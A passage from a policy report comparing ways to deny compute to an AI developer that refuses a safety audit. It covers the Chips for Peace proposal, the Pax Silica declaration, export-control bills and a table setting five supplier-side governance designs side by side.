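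The design also depends on officials wanting to use it, and the chairman of the FTC has already compared the AI developers' request for an exemption to digging a moat. Supporters can reply that section 708 answers some of that criticism, because officials attend the meetings, the agreement expires, and the Attorney General has to consider less restrictive alternatives. Suppliers could prepare a draft agreement in advance so the government could act quickly after a disaster.

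### A club of supplier states

*Chips for Peace* (2024), by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, proposes an agreement among governments instead of companies. The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share civilian nuclear technology under international supervision. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe AI widely, and stopping non-members from undermining either aim, chiefly by controlling the supply of AI hardware.

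The club would need the home countries of the suppliers that are hardest to replace: the United States (Nvidia), Taiwan (TSMC), the Netherlands (ASML) and South Korea (SK Hynix and Samsung). Each government would bind its own companies by law, so Nvidia could not leave if it disliked a rule. Governments would stay because they want chips and a share of the benefits. They also depend on each other, since American chip designers need Taiwanese factories, which need Dutch machines.

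The nearest thing to such a club is Pax Silica, which the United States announced in December 2025 to secure supply chains for semiconductors and AI, according to The Tribune's *India, US, 8 other nations sign pact to safeguard AI supply chains*. On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed its San Francisco Declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore, Australia, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, did not sign.

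In the declaration, reprinted in full in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), the signatories call the protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a "shared endeavor". They promise working groups, five of which have been proposed so far, but set no rules for AI developers and no penalties. The text mostly records what the signatories believe to be important, so it is vaguer than Business Today's description of it as a commitment to stronger safeguards against theft and illicit transfer.

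Pax Silica could still become relevant to safety. Its declaration defines sensitive technologies to include those whose "misuse could pose significant risks" to economic or national security, and one of the proposed groups would work on security and resilience. But the text focuses mainly on hostile actors, economic pressure and broken supply chains, and doesn't obviously cover a careless developer in a member country.

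Congress is considering a more forceful way to hold supplier countries together. The Match Act, which is in the defence bill alongside the Chip Security Act, would restrict the sale of chipmaking equipment to China. Eastland reports that US officials would first negotiate with key allies and then apply the controls directly to foreign companies. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, so the Netherlands would bear much of the cost of a US policy. O'Keefe's promise to share benefits partly addresses this problem, because countries are more likely to stay in a club that benefits them.

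Under *Chips for Peace*, an American regulator would probably know about the attack on the hospitals and could itself demand the audit. If the developer still refused, the United States could forbid American suppliers to serve it and ask the other members to do the same with theirs. A cloud company in the United Arab Emirates that sold to the developer anyway would face penalties at home, and if its government did nothing, the United States could withhold the country's next chips.

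The club would have much more trouble if the United States decided to protect its own developer. The Netherlands could threaten to withhold ASML's machines, but this would hurt every member, including the Netherlands. Pax Silica, as it stood in November 2026, would not require any government to investigate the developer, tell the other governments or refuse the developer anything.

### The five designs compared

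Each design in the table is assumed to include a safety rule that covers the hospital case. The chip row describes usage limits with shared keys, which no supplier had adopted by early December 2026.

| Design | Who must join | Who learns of the refused audit | Who can refuse | If one supplier sells anyway | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Hyperscalers and the larger neoclouds | Each cloud company the developer approaches | Each cloud company, separately | Criticism, or others drop their checks | Outsiders can fill the order |
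| Nvidia's contract terms | Nvidia and its buyers | The cloud company, then Nvidia | Nvidia and the cloud companies | A cloud company loses future chips; nobody punishes Nvidia | Nvidia's own interests, and rival chips |
| Checks built into chips | Chip designers and those who hold the keys | Whoever issues the licences | A majority of the key holders | The new chips stay locked | Older chips, tampering and the danger of a central switch |
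| Section 708 agreement | The US government and the large suppliers | Officials and all participants | All participants, jointly | No penalty under section 708 | Needs a willing government and covers only US law |
| Club of supplier states | Home countries of the main suppliers | The developer's national regulator | Every member government | Penalties at home, then pressure from other members | The strongest member can excuse its own companies |
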